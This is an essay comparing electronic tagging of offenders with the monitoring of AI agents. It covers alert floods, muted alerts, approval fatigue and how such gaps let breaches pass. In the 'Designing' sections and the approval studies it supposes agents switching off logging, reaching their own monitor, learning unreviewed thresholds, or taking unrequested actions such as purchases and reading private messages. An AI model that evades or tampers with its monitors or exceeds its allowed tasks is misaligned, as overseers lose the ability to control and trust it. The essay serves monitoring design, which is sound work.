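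Dead batteries are just as ambiguous. *One in four GPS devices on criminals in L.A. County were faulty* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) describes an audit in which officials blamed defective electronics and batteries that wouldn't hold a charge. The contractor, Sentinel Offender Services, replied that officers were mistaking dead batteries for broken tags and that homeless wearers charged their tags irregularly. Both explanations could be true of different wearers. Some people let the battery die on purpose. One California parolee did so before absconding, and less than two weeks later police found his girlfriend severely beaten.

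Even a working tag can report a breach that didn't happen. For every 20 parolees in the 2007 trial, one-piece tags raised nearly six alerts a day that a parolee had left a place where he was supposed to be. In one of the two counties, half of these alerts cleared within about two minutes, which suggests that the recorded position had drifted while the parolee stayed put. On three occasions a parole agent hadn't updated the zone after a parolee moved house, so the system reported him absent for the whole curfew.

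Help from corrupt staff is the category with the least evidence. A bribed employee could fit a tag badly, dismiss an alert or change the conditions on file, and the record would then show a fault or a compliant wearer. None of the counts above separates out such cases. In three instances in Los Angeles County, Sentinel decided on its own to stop tracking some people. The Los Angeles Times reports no bribery, but it does report that auditors found the contractor's required records of faults and contacts for only three of 139 people before July. With so few records, it would be hard to distinguish a corrupt decision from a careless one.

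The National Institute of Justice standard includes some protection against insiders. The software must give staff different levels of access and record which employee changed a wearer's schedule, zones or address. The system must also be able to detect missing or altered location data. These requirements make the records tamper-evident, just as the fibre-optic cable makes the strap tamper-evident. They don't stop a corrupt employee from ignoring an alert, and they help only if someone else reads the records.

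### Unmonitored people in England and Wales

All of those tests and alerts concern people who had a tag. In March 2026, about 8,900 people in England and Wales were recorded as having an active tagging order but no tag, 24% of everyone who was supposed to have one. The National Audit Office found in July that the prison and probation service was reviewing these cases because it didn't know how many of the people were really unmonitored.

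The 8,900 figure could be too high because it included orders that officials should have closed, or too low because it left out people whose tags had been disconnected for 14 days or more. The service now counts those people as unmonitored, but in March the official total of people on tags still included them.

When the audit came out on 10 July, the Ministry of Justice put the number of unmonitored people at about 5,450, according to *Watchdog sounds alarm on MoJ's tagging ambitions* (Dunton, 2026). The service's indicative tolerable level is 15% of people with an active order, so whether 5,450 is within that level depends on how many people are counted as having one. It would be 14.5% of the roughly 37,600 orders on the March list, but that list included expired orders. Using the cleaned-up June count of about 27,850 people on tags, the unmonitored share would be between 16% and 20%, depending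 on how many of the 5,450 had a disconnected tag and how many had never had one fitted.

Serco's target for fitting visits is to make the two attempts on time in 95% of adult cases. It met this target in February 2026, but only 62% of the people it visited had a tag afterwards. Some were out, some refused, and some orders had the wrong address or arrived late. Since Serco controls only part of this, it may be fair to pay the company for attempts, but the target does not show how many people are on a tag. The service began routinely reporting successful fittings only in May 2026.

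A separate target covers telling officials when a fitting has failed. Serco scored 68% on it in November 2025 and 96% in April 2026. This target matters more for public protection than the one for visits, because a failed fitting leaves no tag to send an alert. Unless Serco reports the failure, a probation officer may take the lack of alerts to mean that the person is complying.

People also go unmonitored when their tags are fitted late. EconoTimes' *U.K. Inspectors Find Electronic Tags Were Often Installed Late* reports that inspectors judged 55% of GPS and radio-frequency tags to have been fitted promptly. Someone tagged late appears as monitored in the next count, which doesn't show the days without a tag. The National Audit Office found that the service couldn't reliably tell how long people went unmonitored or whether they reoffended in that time. The service looked for links between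 tagging failures and serious further offences and found no increase, but its records are poor, so this is only mildly reassuring.

### What tests and counts miss

A bench test can show that a new tag reports a cut strap within three minutes, but not how often the strap will raise false alerts after months of wear or whether anyone is wearing the tag. Test conditions can also exclude a known weakness. One of California's complaints about 3M's tags was an "at rest" mode that reduced tracking when the tag stopped moving. For many tests in the 2016 standard, a machine keeps the tag moving so that it won't enter such a mode. This makes results easier to compare, but these tests don't show how well the tag tracks a wearer who is still, such as during sleep.

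A coverage count has the opposite weakness. It includes everyone, but it counts a tag as working if it is in contact, even if its cuff comes off without an alert. The count also depends on how long a tag must be out of contact before its wearer no longer counts as monitored. In England and Wales, a wearer whose tag has been out of contact for 13 days still counts.

Estimating how many breaches a system detects requires both equipment tests and coverage counts. Suppose a working tag detects 95% of breaches and one person in five has no working tag. If everyone breaches at the same rate, the system detects 76% of breaches. If the people without a working tag breach twice as often, which is plausible when some of them refused to wear one, the system detects 63%. The precision of its alerts would be the same in both cases, because people without a working tag trigger none.

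### Designing monitors for AI agents

A company that monitors AI agents should start by counting the agents it isn't monitoring. Courts issue an order for each person who must wear a tag, but a company may have no full list of its agents, because an engineer can start one on a laptop and one agent can start others. The company has to build the list from a source other than the monitor, such as its bills for model use or its records of login credentials. The useful figure is the share of agent activity that reaches the monitor. Like Serco's count of visits, the number of teams asked to install the monitor doesn't measure coverage.

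The monitor should also raise an alert when records stop arriving. If log entries are numbered and the agent's software sends a regular signal, a missing entry or signal can trigger the alert by itself. The software around the agent can then hold the agent's requests until the logs return, before anyone knows whether the cause was a fault or evasion. A logging failure would also stop legitimate work, so an operator might allow short gaps for agents that can only read files. The longest gap allowed should depend on how much damage the agent could do in that time, and for some agents it should be only seconds.

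Tampering should have its own category of alert, separate from misconduct and technical faults. An agent tidying up a server might switch off logging by accident, much as a worn strap can raise a tamper alert. If the company files this as misconduct, its count of harmful actions will be wrong, and if it files this as a fault, nobody may ask which agent did it. The alert should record what changed and which account changed it, and a reviewer should judge intent.

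The most important design difference is that an AI agent's monitor can be kept outside the agent's permissions. A person wearing a tag has to carry and charge it, and can cut the strap with scissors. An agent doesn't need any access to its monitor, so the account it runs under should not be able to edit logs, change alert thresholds or stop the monitoring software. Staff need a way to turn off a faulty monitor, and using it should leave a record that they can't delete. A software monitor can therefore be both tamper-resistant and tamper-evident without the danger of a strap that can't be cut.

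The failure rates for straps and batteries don't carry over to AI agents, and separating the monitor from the agent doesn't guarantee safety. A flaw in the permissions could give a capable agent access to the monitor. An agent could also do harm through access it is allowed to have. Complete and timely logs would record the harmful action, but the monitor would still have to recognise it as harmful.

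## Alert records and audits: how agencies handle alert floods

Agencies keep some record of how many alerts working tags produce and, less often, of what staff did about them. The newest figures come from a review that the Ministry of Justice commissioned and the National Audit Office cited in July 2026. The review estimated that tags in England and Wales produce between 530,000 and 3 million alerts a year, or 19 to 107 for each of the roughly 28,000 people wearing them. At three minutes per alert, staff would need between 26,500 and 150,000 hours a year to review them all, so the estimate is little help in planning how many people to employ.

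### Following 100 alerts

The review also gives the share of alerts that reach each later stage, again as ranges. Applied to 100 alerts, they work out like this:

| Stage | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that staff must review | 100 | 100 |
| Caused by software errors | 3 | 10 |
| Lead to a breach pack | 10 | 50 |
| Breach pack has a recorded outcome | 2 | 13 or 14 |
| Recorded outcome is "no further action" | about 1 | about 6 |
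| Recorded outcome is some kind of action | about 1 | about 7 |

For every 100 alerts, then, officials are recorded as acting on between 1 and 7. They may have acted on more, because a probation officer can phone the wearer, or the police can arrest him, without anyone recording the outcome. If officials acted on the unrecorded packs as often as on the recorded ones, between 5 and 26 alerts in 100 led to action. That estimate is probably too high, because a decision to do nothing is less likely to be recorded than an arrest.

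"No further action" doesn't mean that the alert was false, either. The wearer may have been in hospital, or ten minutes late, or clearly in breach on a night when the police had nobody to send. Police also told the National Audit Office that courts frequently re-impose the same bail conditions after a breach, which gives officers little reason to pursue one. The auditors couldn't check this because nobody routinely analyses the court data. These figures therefore show how much work the alerts cause and how little anyone records of the results, but they don't measure the alerts' precision.

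Part of the spread in these estimates may come from different ways of counting alerts. If the low estimate of alerts goes with the high share that become breach packs, and the high estimate with the low share, the number of packs is similar, at 265,000 or 300,000 a year. This could happen if a flickering signal counted as one alert in one estimate and as five in the other.

### American counts

Armstrong and Freeman (2011), in *Examining GPS Monitoring Alerts Triggered By Sex Offenders*, studied alert records from Maricopa County, Arizona, where a new law had made GPS tags compulsory for people on probation for dangerous crimes against children. The study included everyone in the county who came under the law and was sentenced after 1 November 2006 (154 people, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance), so the researchers can't have picked out the troublesome cases. They used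 two years of official alert data and interviewed people who worked with the programme.

The main cause of alerts was loss of the satellite signal. Alerts without a violation took up a large share of the department's resources, and Armstrong and Freeman thought that officers might become complacent about the real ones, though the alert data couldn't establish that. They took the fact that genuine breaches of zones and hours were fairly rare as some support for the idea that tags deter, but this rarity also lowers the share of alerts that are real. Real violations were more likely to be tampering, after which the tag could no longer show where the wearer was.

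In 2007 a legislative study committee in Arizona looked at 140 people on GPS tags and found 35,601 false alerts and 463 confirmed violations, according to the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism. That is 77 false alerts for each confirmed violation, or a precision of 1.3%. Each wearer set off an average of about five false alerts a week and had about three confirmed violations a year. Some real violations probably went unconfirmed, so the true precision may be a little higher, but it would take a very large number of them to raise it much.

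The Associated Press asked agencies across the United States for comparable numbers. The 21 that replied logged 256,408 alarms from 26,343 people in April 2013, or about ten per wearer. The workload per officer varied widely. Texas's 230 parole officers had 944 alerts a day, about four each, while Delaware's 31 field officers had 514, nearly 17 each. The agencies chose whether to answer and didn't all count the same things, so the average per wearer is only a rough estimate.

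| Programme | Alerts per wearer per month | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 2026 review | 1.6 to 9 | All alerts, including software errors |
| California state parole, 2014 | Up to 5 | Alerts sent to parole agents |
| 21 US agencies, April 2013 | 10 | Alarms the agencies logged |
| Tennessee, audit sample of 68 | 17 | Alerts over ten months |
| Arizona, 2007 | 21 | False alerts and confirmed violations |
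| Los Angeles County, early 2014 | 60 to 70 | Messages to probation officers |

Los Angeles County's officers received at least twelve times as many alerts per wearer as California's parole agents did. Some of the gap may be due to differences between the wearers, since many in the county had no home where they could charge a tag. But the state had required its suppliers since 2011 to separate urgent alerts from routine ones, while nearly all of the county's choices about alerts increased their number.

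### The Los Angeles County flood

The Los Angeles Times' *GPS monitoring alerts overwhelm probation officers* (2014) describes how alerts flooded the county's officers. The county had marked more than 4,800 schools and parks as forbidden zones, about one per square mile, and the system raised an alert whenever a tag passed one. About 300 wearers set off 7,500 of these alerts a month. A union official who also worked as a probation supervisor said that riding one metro line would trigger ten alerts. Until November 2013 the system also sent every alert to every officer who supervised anyone by GPS, so on some mornings a deputy would find more than 1,000 new messages. One deputy said that an officer in that position "will delete them all without reading any".

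Ending the group messages reduced the number of alerts, but the system still sent more than 20,000 a month. A little over a third were zone alerts, and most of the rest concerned blocked signals and low batteries.

The county's audit of 219 people over six weeks in August and September 2013 found that defective electronics were also generating excessive false alarms. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that one man's tag had needed replacing 11 times in a year. Another person spent 45 days wearing a tag that the contractor knew was faulty.

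The faults also made true alerts easier to dismiss. On one overnight shift, 65 wearers set off 135 alerts, and officers responded to none of them. One wearer set off seven tamper alerts, which the probation office attributed to a possible equipment malfunction. That was a reasonable guess, since a quarter of the county's devices were faulty, but the office could just as easily have made the same guess about someone who was removing his tag.

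In February 2014 the county's probation chief called the programme "a blueprint of how not to implement a GPS program", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probation officials concede failures in GPS tracking of felons* (2014). He blamed the vendor and his own managers, who had never required deputies to follow up on alerts.

### Reviewing everything

Staff in England and Wales must look at every alert, but the rule doesn't set an order of priority. National Audit Office auditors who visited one police force saw long unmonitored periods among high-risk offenders alongside short gaps with technical causes, and officers often seemed to treat the two alike.

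When there aren't enough staff, officers stop following the rule. A Tennessee audit, which the Associated Press also covered, found that officers had failed to clear or confirm 80% of the 11,347 alerts from a sample of 68 people on GPS tags. Officers in the tracking unit had about 40 wearers each, against a recommended 25. If the sample was typical, each officer received more than 30 alerts every working day. The officers also skipped other tasks, such as checking that sex offenders went to mandatory counselling. This reduced supervision for people whom the state had tagged because they needed extra supervision.

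A rule to review every alert turns into triage once there are more alerts than staff can review. In Los Angeles, a deputy chief said that most officers tried to pick out the serious messages and focus on them. Each officer was in effect using their own criteria, and nobody could check which messages they left out.

Treating every alert as a breach can harm wearers who followed the rules. One wearer in Wisconsin spent four days in jail because his tag had no GPS signal for much of a two-hour period. He said he had been in an approved university class, and his professor confirmed it. The Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism spoke to 13 wearers with similar complaints, though they aren't a representative sample of everyone on a tag. The state's corrections department replied that its system was reliable, but it had never audited the system and kept no statistics on how many alerts wearers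 triggered or how often alerts led to jail.

### Switching alerts off

Officials in Orange County, Florida, had so many alerts that they went to the other extreme and halted every real-time notification except the one for removing a tag. A man awaiting trial for a home invasion then broke his curfew 53 times in one month, and nobody responded. Prosecutors say that during one of those absences, in September 2012, he shot three people and killed a 19-year-old who was due to testify against him. He pleaded not guilty.

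Someone later counted the 53 breaches, so the system must have kept recording them. A wearer with 53 curfew alerts in a month is either ignoring his curfew or wearing a broken tag, and both need attention. A weekly list of the wearers with the most muted alerts would have taken a few minutes to read and would very probably have included this wearer.

It is less clear that live alerts would have stopped him. An internal investigation found that no officers were on duty to respond after 9pm, and that the programme had too few staff to schedule disciplinary hearings for violations. The county had also switched off alerts for everyone, regardless of risk, although prosecutors had argued at this man's bail hearing that he was too dangerous to release.

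Cases like this reach the news because somebody died. No reporter hears about a county that mutes its curfew alerts and misses only people whose buses ran late, so the Florida case can't show how often muting does harm. It does show that a department can miss a blatant pattern while still collecting the data.

### Minimum durations and other filters

A gentler remedy is to ignore alerts that clear quickly on their own. Federal probation officers in Syracuse, New York, asked their monitoring company to contact them only if an alert lasted more than five minutes. They missed 46 alerts in nine weeks from one defendant, including the one he set off by removing his tag. He then raped a ten-year-old girl and killed her mother. A judge reported that officers in 12 of the 94 federal court districts routinely ignored short alerts, and federal court officials ordered them to stop.

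A five-minute minimum makes sense for lost signals and short absences, where the length of an alert is a fair guide to how much it matters. The two-minute absences in California's 2007 trial, for example, were probably just drift in the recorded positions. But the officers were wrong to apply the same minimum to tampering alerts, whose length is no guide to their importance, because removing a tag takes moments and the damage lasts.

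Los Angeles County planned a filter that suited its problem better. Software would calculate how fast each wearer was moving and ignore zone alerts from anyone travelling quickly, because the zones exist to stop people from lingering near schools. The department meant this as a stopgap until it could replace the 4,800 default zones with a few chosen for each wearer. California's parole agents, by contrast, were neglecting zones, according to researchers whose findings the National Institute of Justice summarised. The researchers recommended making zones compulsory.

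Other proposals in Los Angeles would have cut alerts by giving up some of the monitoring. The contractor suggested recording locations less often to save the batteries, but the probation department rejected the idea. The contractor also encouraged the sheriff to widen the virtual perimeter around police stations where jail inmates worked, because the buildings distorted the signal and caused false escape alarms. With the wider perimeter, an inmate could get a block away before the alarm sounded.

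### The Metropolitan Police pilot

London's Metropolitan Police is testing a minimum duration on a large scale, acting on curfew and battery breaches by lower-risk wearers only when they last at least an hour. The pilot, announced in October 2026, covers people on court bail and runs until the spring. The force gives priority to domestic abusers and other high-risk offenders. Black Country Radio reported that the force expects breaches requiring police action to fall by more than 15%. The commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, says his officers deal with over 100 tag breaches a day, so the reduction would be at least 15 a day if that figure covers the same cases.

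The limit may stop being harmless if wearers exploit it, and they could easily have learned of it from the national news. Suppose that officers receive 100 breaches a day and that 15 are short and low-risk. Under the pilot they would act on no more than 85. If wearers then start going out for 50 minutes and the short breaches triple to 45, officers would have 130 breaches to review but would still act on no more than 85. Measured by breaches requiring action, the pilot would look as successful as before, even though the curfew had become an hour looser for anyone willing to use the gap.

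The effect may be small. A wearer can't be sure how the police have classed him, and an officer may still come. If the police are right that courts tend to renew bail on the same terms, some wearers already expect little to happen after a short breach, so the pilot gives up less deterrence than it seems to. Some who would have stayed out for three hours might come back within one. But a union representative in Los Angeles said that wearers there knew how seldom anyone responded to an alert. If wearers could work that out from experience, they can also read about a one-hour rule.

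The force could find out whether wearers had learned the limit by comparing how long absences lasted before and during the pilot. A cluster of absences just under an hour would be good evidence that they had, if it did not appear before the pilot or in forces without the rule. Adding up each person's short absences would also reduce the incentive to stay just under the limit, since ten absences of 50 minutes come to more than eight hours. The prison and probation service was due to review its policy on accumulated time for court bail this year.

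Frequency might be a better basis than duration for deciding which breaches to pursue. The Sentinel's *Top Met cops want to end justice strain* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Rowley put the number of tagged offenders in breach at around 150 a week. The other figure, more than 100 breaches a day, comes to over 700 a week. The two figures are ten months apart and may not count the same people, but if both are roughly right, each offender in breach averages four or five breaches a week. A fairly small group would then be causing most of the work, and a rule based on the length of each absence treats them the same as someone who was absent once because they missed a bus.

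### Sorting alerts before they reach an officer

Under central screening, a dedicated team reviews alerts first, clears the routine ones and passes on the rest. The Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism found that the state's GPS programme generated more than 260,000 alerts in May 2017, and that corrections officials sorted 81,000 of them by hand, about 2,600 a day. That month the state's monitoring centre lost its phone connection with 895 wearers a total of 56,853 times, an average of about 64 times each. Officers supervising people in the field could not have handled that many alerts. In California, 89% of parole agents said that GPS took more time than traditional supervision, and the researchers there recommended a monitoring centre to screen alerts. Orange County, California, has one, which sorts alerts by priority and reports violations to the assigned officer, according to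 the Orange County Probation Department's *Continuous Electronic Monitoring with GPS* (2025).

A screening team costs money even in months when nothing goes wrong, which makes it easy to cut. Tennessee closed its round-the-clock centre in 2011 for budget reasons, after lawmakers had more than doubled the number of sex offenders who had to wear a tag. An audit the following year found that nobody had cleared 80% of alerts.

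Screening also adds a step that can fail, because the screener has to pass alerts on to the police or the courts. In Florida's Ninth Judicial Circuit, a small private company had one person on call for 81 wearers and no system for reporting GPS violations to either.

Agencies can set risk tiers by wearer as well as by type of alert. In England and Wales, Serco must already respond faster for the small group of "specials", and the National Audit Office recommends that the service consider a risk-based approach to all alerts. In the Florida case, this approach would have let the county mute curfew alerts for most people but keep them live for a defendant whom prosecutors considered dangerous. But a wearer wrongly placed in the low tier gets too little attention, and nobody reads the alerts that could reveal the mistake. Somebody therefore has to read a few low-tier alerts to check whether the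 wearers belong there.

### Asking the wearer to put it right

The Associated Press found that staff could often resolve a low battery or a lost signal by asking the wearer to recharge the tag or stand near a window. It also found that in most states officials rarely responded in person because a phone call was enough.

The prison and probation service in England and Wales wants to automate that call. Its planned "e-surveillance" system would alert wearers in near real time when they breach a condition, so they can correct themselves, and would notify officials through a separate tool. The prototype was on hold until June 2026 and has no date for wider use, so there are no results.

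Besides saving time, reminders should raise the share of deliberate breaches among the alerts that remain. Most people who forgot to charge their tags will do so when reminded, while most people who have decided to break a condition will ignore the reminder. But wearers also learn from each reminder what the system has detected and how quickly, and a wearer who returns home each time his phone buzzes has found out how far he can go. The service would need to record corrected breaches and check who has many of them.

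### Designing alert queues for AI agents

A company running AI agents can avoid the gap in the English records by requiring staff to record separately whether an alert was true and what anyone did about it before they close it. A single "no further action" box doesn't show whether the alert was false or the reviewer had no time to pursue a true one. The form also needs a "not reviewed" option, or busy staff will pick whichever answer lets them close the alert.

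The company should then publish precision and outcomes separately for each type of alert. Suppose a monitor raises 900 alerts a day about unusual network addresses, of which 0.2% are true, and 100 about changes to logging, of which 20% are true. Its overall precision is about 2%, and someone who saw only that number might conclude that the whole system was failing and raise every threshold, losing the useful alerts along with the useless ones. The company should keep the thresholds out of anything the agents can read, including documents that might end up in training data. Wisconsin's corrections department refused to release its procedures for handling lost signals on similar grounds. That was defensible, but the department could have published how many alerts it received without revealing anything sensitive.

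Broken sensors should be fixed before more sophisticated remedies are tried, because a filter built around a fault will hide real alerts that look like the fault. For an AI agent, the equivalent of a bad strap might be a logging tool that drops entries, or a classifier that starts failing everything after a model upgrade. The share of alerts that repairs can remove will vary. Fixing the loss of satellite signal indoors could have removed most of Arizona's alerts, but no one was able to do it. In England and Wales, software errors cause at most a tenth of alerts.

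Operators will still want to mute some alert types, but they should always keep reviewing a random sample of the muted alerts. If a muted type produces 10,000 alerts a month and reviewers find nothing harmful in a random 300, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are harmful. Reviewing the sample takes 15 hours at three minutes per alert. That result could still mean nearly 100 harmful actions a month, so sampling can show that a muted type has become important but is likely to miss a rare disaster. Operators should not mute alerts about irreversible actions. For other types, software can count the muted alerts from each agent and each user account and send the highest counts to a person, a check that Orange County lacked.

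An operator matching the number of live alerts to review capacity should count the work that follows a true alert as well as the review itself. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each alert could in theory read 160 in an eight-hour day. If one alert in twenty also needs two hours of investigation, the average rises to nine minutes and the limit falls to 53, with no slack for busy periods. A Los Angeles union representative made this point about the county's plans, saying that officers rarely had time to check even a smaller number of alerts because each one meant dropping everything else.

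The counts won't transfer to AI agents, because an agent's logs don't depend on batteries or satellite signals. A model can also read every muted alert in full for little money, an option no tagging agency has had. The model may miss the same problems as the monitor, though, so a person should still read some of the alerts it dismisses.

A wearer might learn a fixed limit from experience, for instance that nobody comes when he is 50 minutes late. An agent that keeps no memory between tasks can't discover through experience that nobody reviews transfers under a certain size, but it could read the rule in a company document, or pick it up in training if small transfers went unpunished there. In either case, a limit that varies at random, with occasional checks below it, would be harder to exploit, and software can apply one far more easily than a police force can.

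## Experiments on alert fatigue

Los Angeles County's probation officers had too many alerts, most of them were false or trivial, and real danger was rare. Any of these conditions could make someone miss an alert that matters. Researchers can't separate the effects of these conditions using agency records, but they can in experiments by changing one condition at a time.

The remedy for alert fatigue depends on its cause. Someone who has seen many false alerts may doubt the next one, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. More accurate alerts should help. Someone who almost never finds anything may search less thoroughly, however good the equipment is. Someone with too much work may never get to the alert, and needs fewer alerts or more colleagues.

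### Trust after false alerts

Breznitz, the psychologist who wrote *Cry Wolf* (1984), studied false alarms by threatening volunteers with an electric shock. Participants had three minutes, spread over three successive warnings, to protect themselves, and most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz found that false alarms affected both people's fear and their protective behaviour. Public warnings seem to become less effective in a similar way. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) reports that when a hazard produces many false alarms, people become less likely over time to act on its warnings.

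Someone reviewing an AI agent's actions is rarely in personal danger, so a task in which people respond to a machine's alerts is a closer comparison. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The students had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Three of the four groups had an automated aid that alerted them when it detected a failure, and the researchers told these students in advance what kind of mistakes it would make.

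| Aid | Alerts that were true | Failures the aid missed | Mean time to respond to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alerts | 40 of 72 | 0 of 40 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 32 of 40 | 0.88 seconds |

Students whose aid gave false alerts responded more slowly than students with no aid. They still agreed with 93% of the true alerts, but they apparently checked the gauge first. Some of that delay was sensible, since only 56% of the aid's alerts were true. But their joystick control was also worse than that of students with no aid, even while the aid was silent. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked participants' eyes in a related simulation of drone flights (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). Frequent false alerts drew participants' attention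 towards the gauges and away from other tasks.

In other laboratory experiments, most participants left many alarms unanswered when at least half were false. That threshold is close to Axelsson's guess for computer security. The share of false alerts from the Arizona tags was far higher.

The experiment doesn't justify designing a monitor to err towards misses, because the students could read the gauge themselves. Those with the miss-prone aid caught about 95% of the failures it missed. Nobody can check every action of an AI agent that takes thousands an hour. Each group also had only eight students, and they worked for less than an hour, which is too short to show how trust declines over months.

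### Rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) with 20 adults, who looked for tools among toys, birds, clothes and fruit. Ten of them missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 19% when 1 in 10 did and 31% when 1 in 50 did. They had no time limit and no faulty aid, so overload and distrust don't explain the misses.

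The other ten participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and their miss rates fell to 4%, 10% and 10%. Many had evidently seen the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. The key seems to work only for easy searches. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that neither a correction key nor a request to confirm each answer removed the effect in harder searches.

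Studies of radiologists test whether rarity affects trained people. An earlier laboratory study found no significant effect, which Fleck and Mitroff thought made sense because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image and are unlikely to answer by reflex. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a later study in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of an urban hospital over nine months. Six radiologists then read all 100 in one session. WBUR (2011) reports that they missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% in the clinic.

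In the clinic, the radiologists knew about the experiment but not which scans belonged to it. In the session, they knew that every case was a test, so the two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. Wolfe also warned against treating 30% as the hospital's usual miss rate. Even so, the gap is large enough to undermine the idea that training and a slower pace protect people from the effect.

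How often each kind of target appears also affects whether people spot it. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports data from the mobile game Airport Scanner, in which players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who blocks a careless file deletion every day may therefore still miss the one agent a year that switches off its own logging.

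Inattention seems to explain many of these misses. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reached that conclusion after tracking mind wandering in 60 people during searches. A second reviewer should help with such lapses, because two people are unlikely to lose focus at the same moment. But *Errors in visual search* found that people miss some faint targets repeatedly, although they miss clearly visible ones more or less at random. If a harmful action is hard to recognise, a second reviewer may well miss it too.

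### How people approve AI agents' actions

Coding agents ask for permission so often that they may overload users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent had been running with automatic approval. Some users chose that setting because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, so even an attentive user couldn't have judged it. The paper covers only cases where something went wrong, so it doesn't show how often automatic approval causes problems.

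Anthropic found that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. That figure is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would also accept nearly all of them. In a later experiment by the company, testers let most of the planted dangerous commands through, which is much stronger evidence.

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

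The reasons for interrupting make this less reassuring. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Preventing a dangerous action was not among the main reasons listed. People were clearly supervising the quality of the work, but the data don't show that they would catch a harmful action. More automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean more trust, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or deadline pressure.

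*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approval directly in an experiment. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided on every action. For another, an AI reviewer allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. The last group first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

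| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 18 | 60% |
| AI reviewer, then participant | 10 | 54% |
| Participant's own rules, then participant | 10.9 | 40% |

Fatigue is a poor explanation for these approvals. Participants who decided on every action themselves spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18, so they hardly had time to tire, and unrequested actions were common. They read a plain description of each action and often thought it was fine. Some of those judgements are defensible. For example, over 80% of participants who saw a request to phone the airport and confirm a flight approved it, and many real users would be glad of the call. Excluding the phone call, participants still approved 40% of the unrequested actions that the AI reviewer had referred to them.

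People who set their own rules did worst, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They felt no less in control than the other participants. Yan assigned later recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised, but the overall result suggests that users' own sense of how well they supervise an agent is unreliable.

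### What happened when researchers tried remedies

Technology companies tend to favour sending people fewer approval requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity told the US government that approval fatigue was a core weakness, and that Microsoft wanted only higher-impact or uncertain actions to reach people. In Yan's experiment, cutting prompts by about 40% did not increase the share of unrequested actions that people blocked. However, a two-minute task is too short to be a fair test of a remedy for fatigue, and fewer prompts might help someone who has been approving actions all day.

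Explanations have a mixed record. In the laboratory experiments where people ignored alarms that were often false, they ignored far fewer when they could check whether an alarm was valid. The wording of an alarm can also help. *Combating Cry Wolf* (Fallon, 2004) found that people responded more appropriately to spoken alarms that sounded urgent, though the effect would presumably wear off if every alarm sounded urgent. But *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier, and all of Yan's participants had plain-language descriptions.

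Breaks and rotation should help if wandering attention is the main problem, but they are unlikely to be enough. Fleck and Mitroff encouraged their participants to take a break every 200 pictures, but people without the correction key still missed 31% of the rarest tools.

Many attempts to make people search more carefully have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including forcing people to wait before answering, showing the picture in two halves, and using an eye tracker to point out areas they hadn't looked at. Incentives have worked better. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved the detection of rare targets, although rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

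Changing the question helped more. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people picked the item most like the target in every picture, whether or not a target was there, and this sharply reduced the low-prevalence effect. But someone then has to decide whether each selected item is a target, and Becker and colleagues note that the effect returned when another team added that decision.

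The most promising remedy is to plant test cases. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven approaches and only one improved the detection of rare targets. That approach inserted short bursts in which half the pictures contained a target and people were told whether they had answered correctly. In a simulated baggage check with targets in 2% of pictures, the bursts reduced misses to the level seen when targets were common, but people also reported more targets that weren't there. Later studies of cervical-cancer and baggage screeners found a real improvement in telling targets from non-targets, though Chen and Howe note that the benefit fades within a few dozen pictures.

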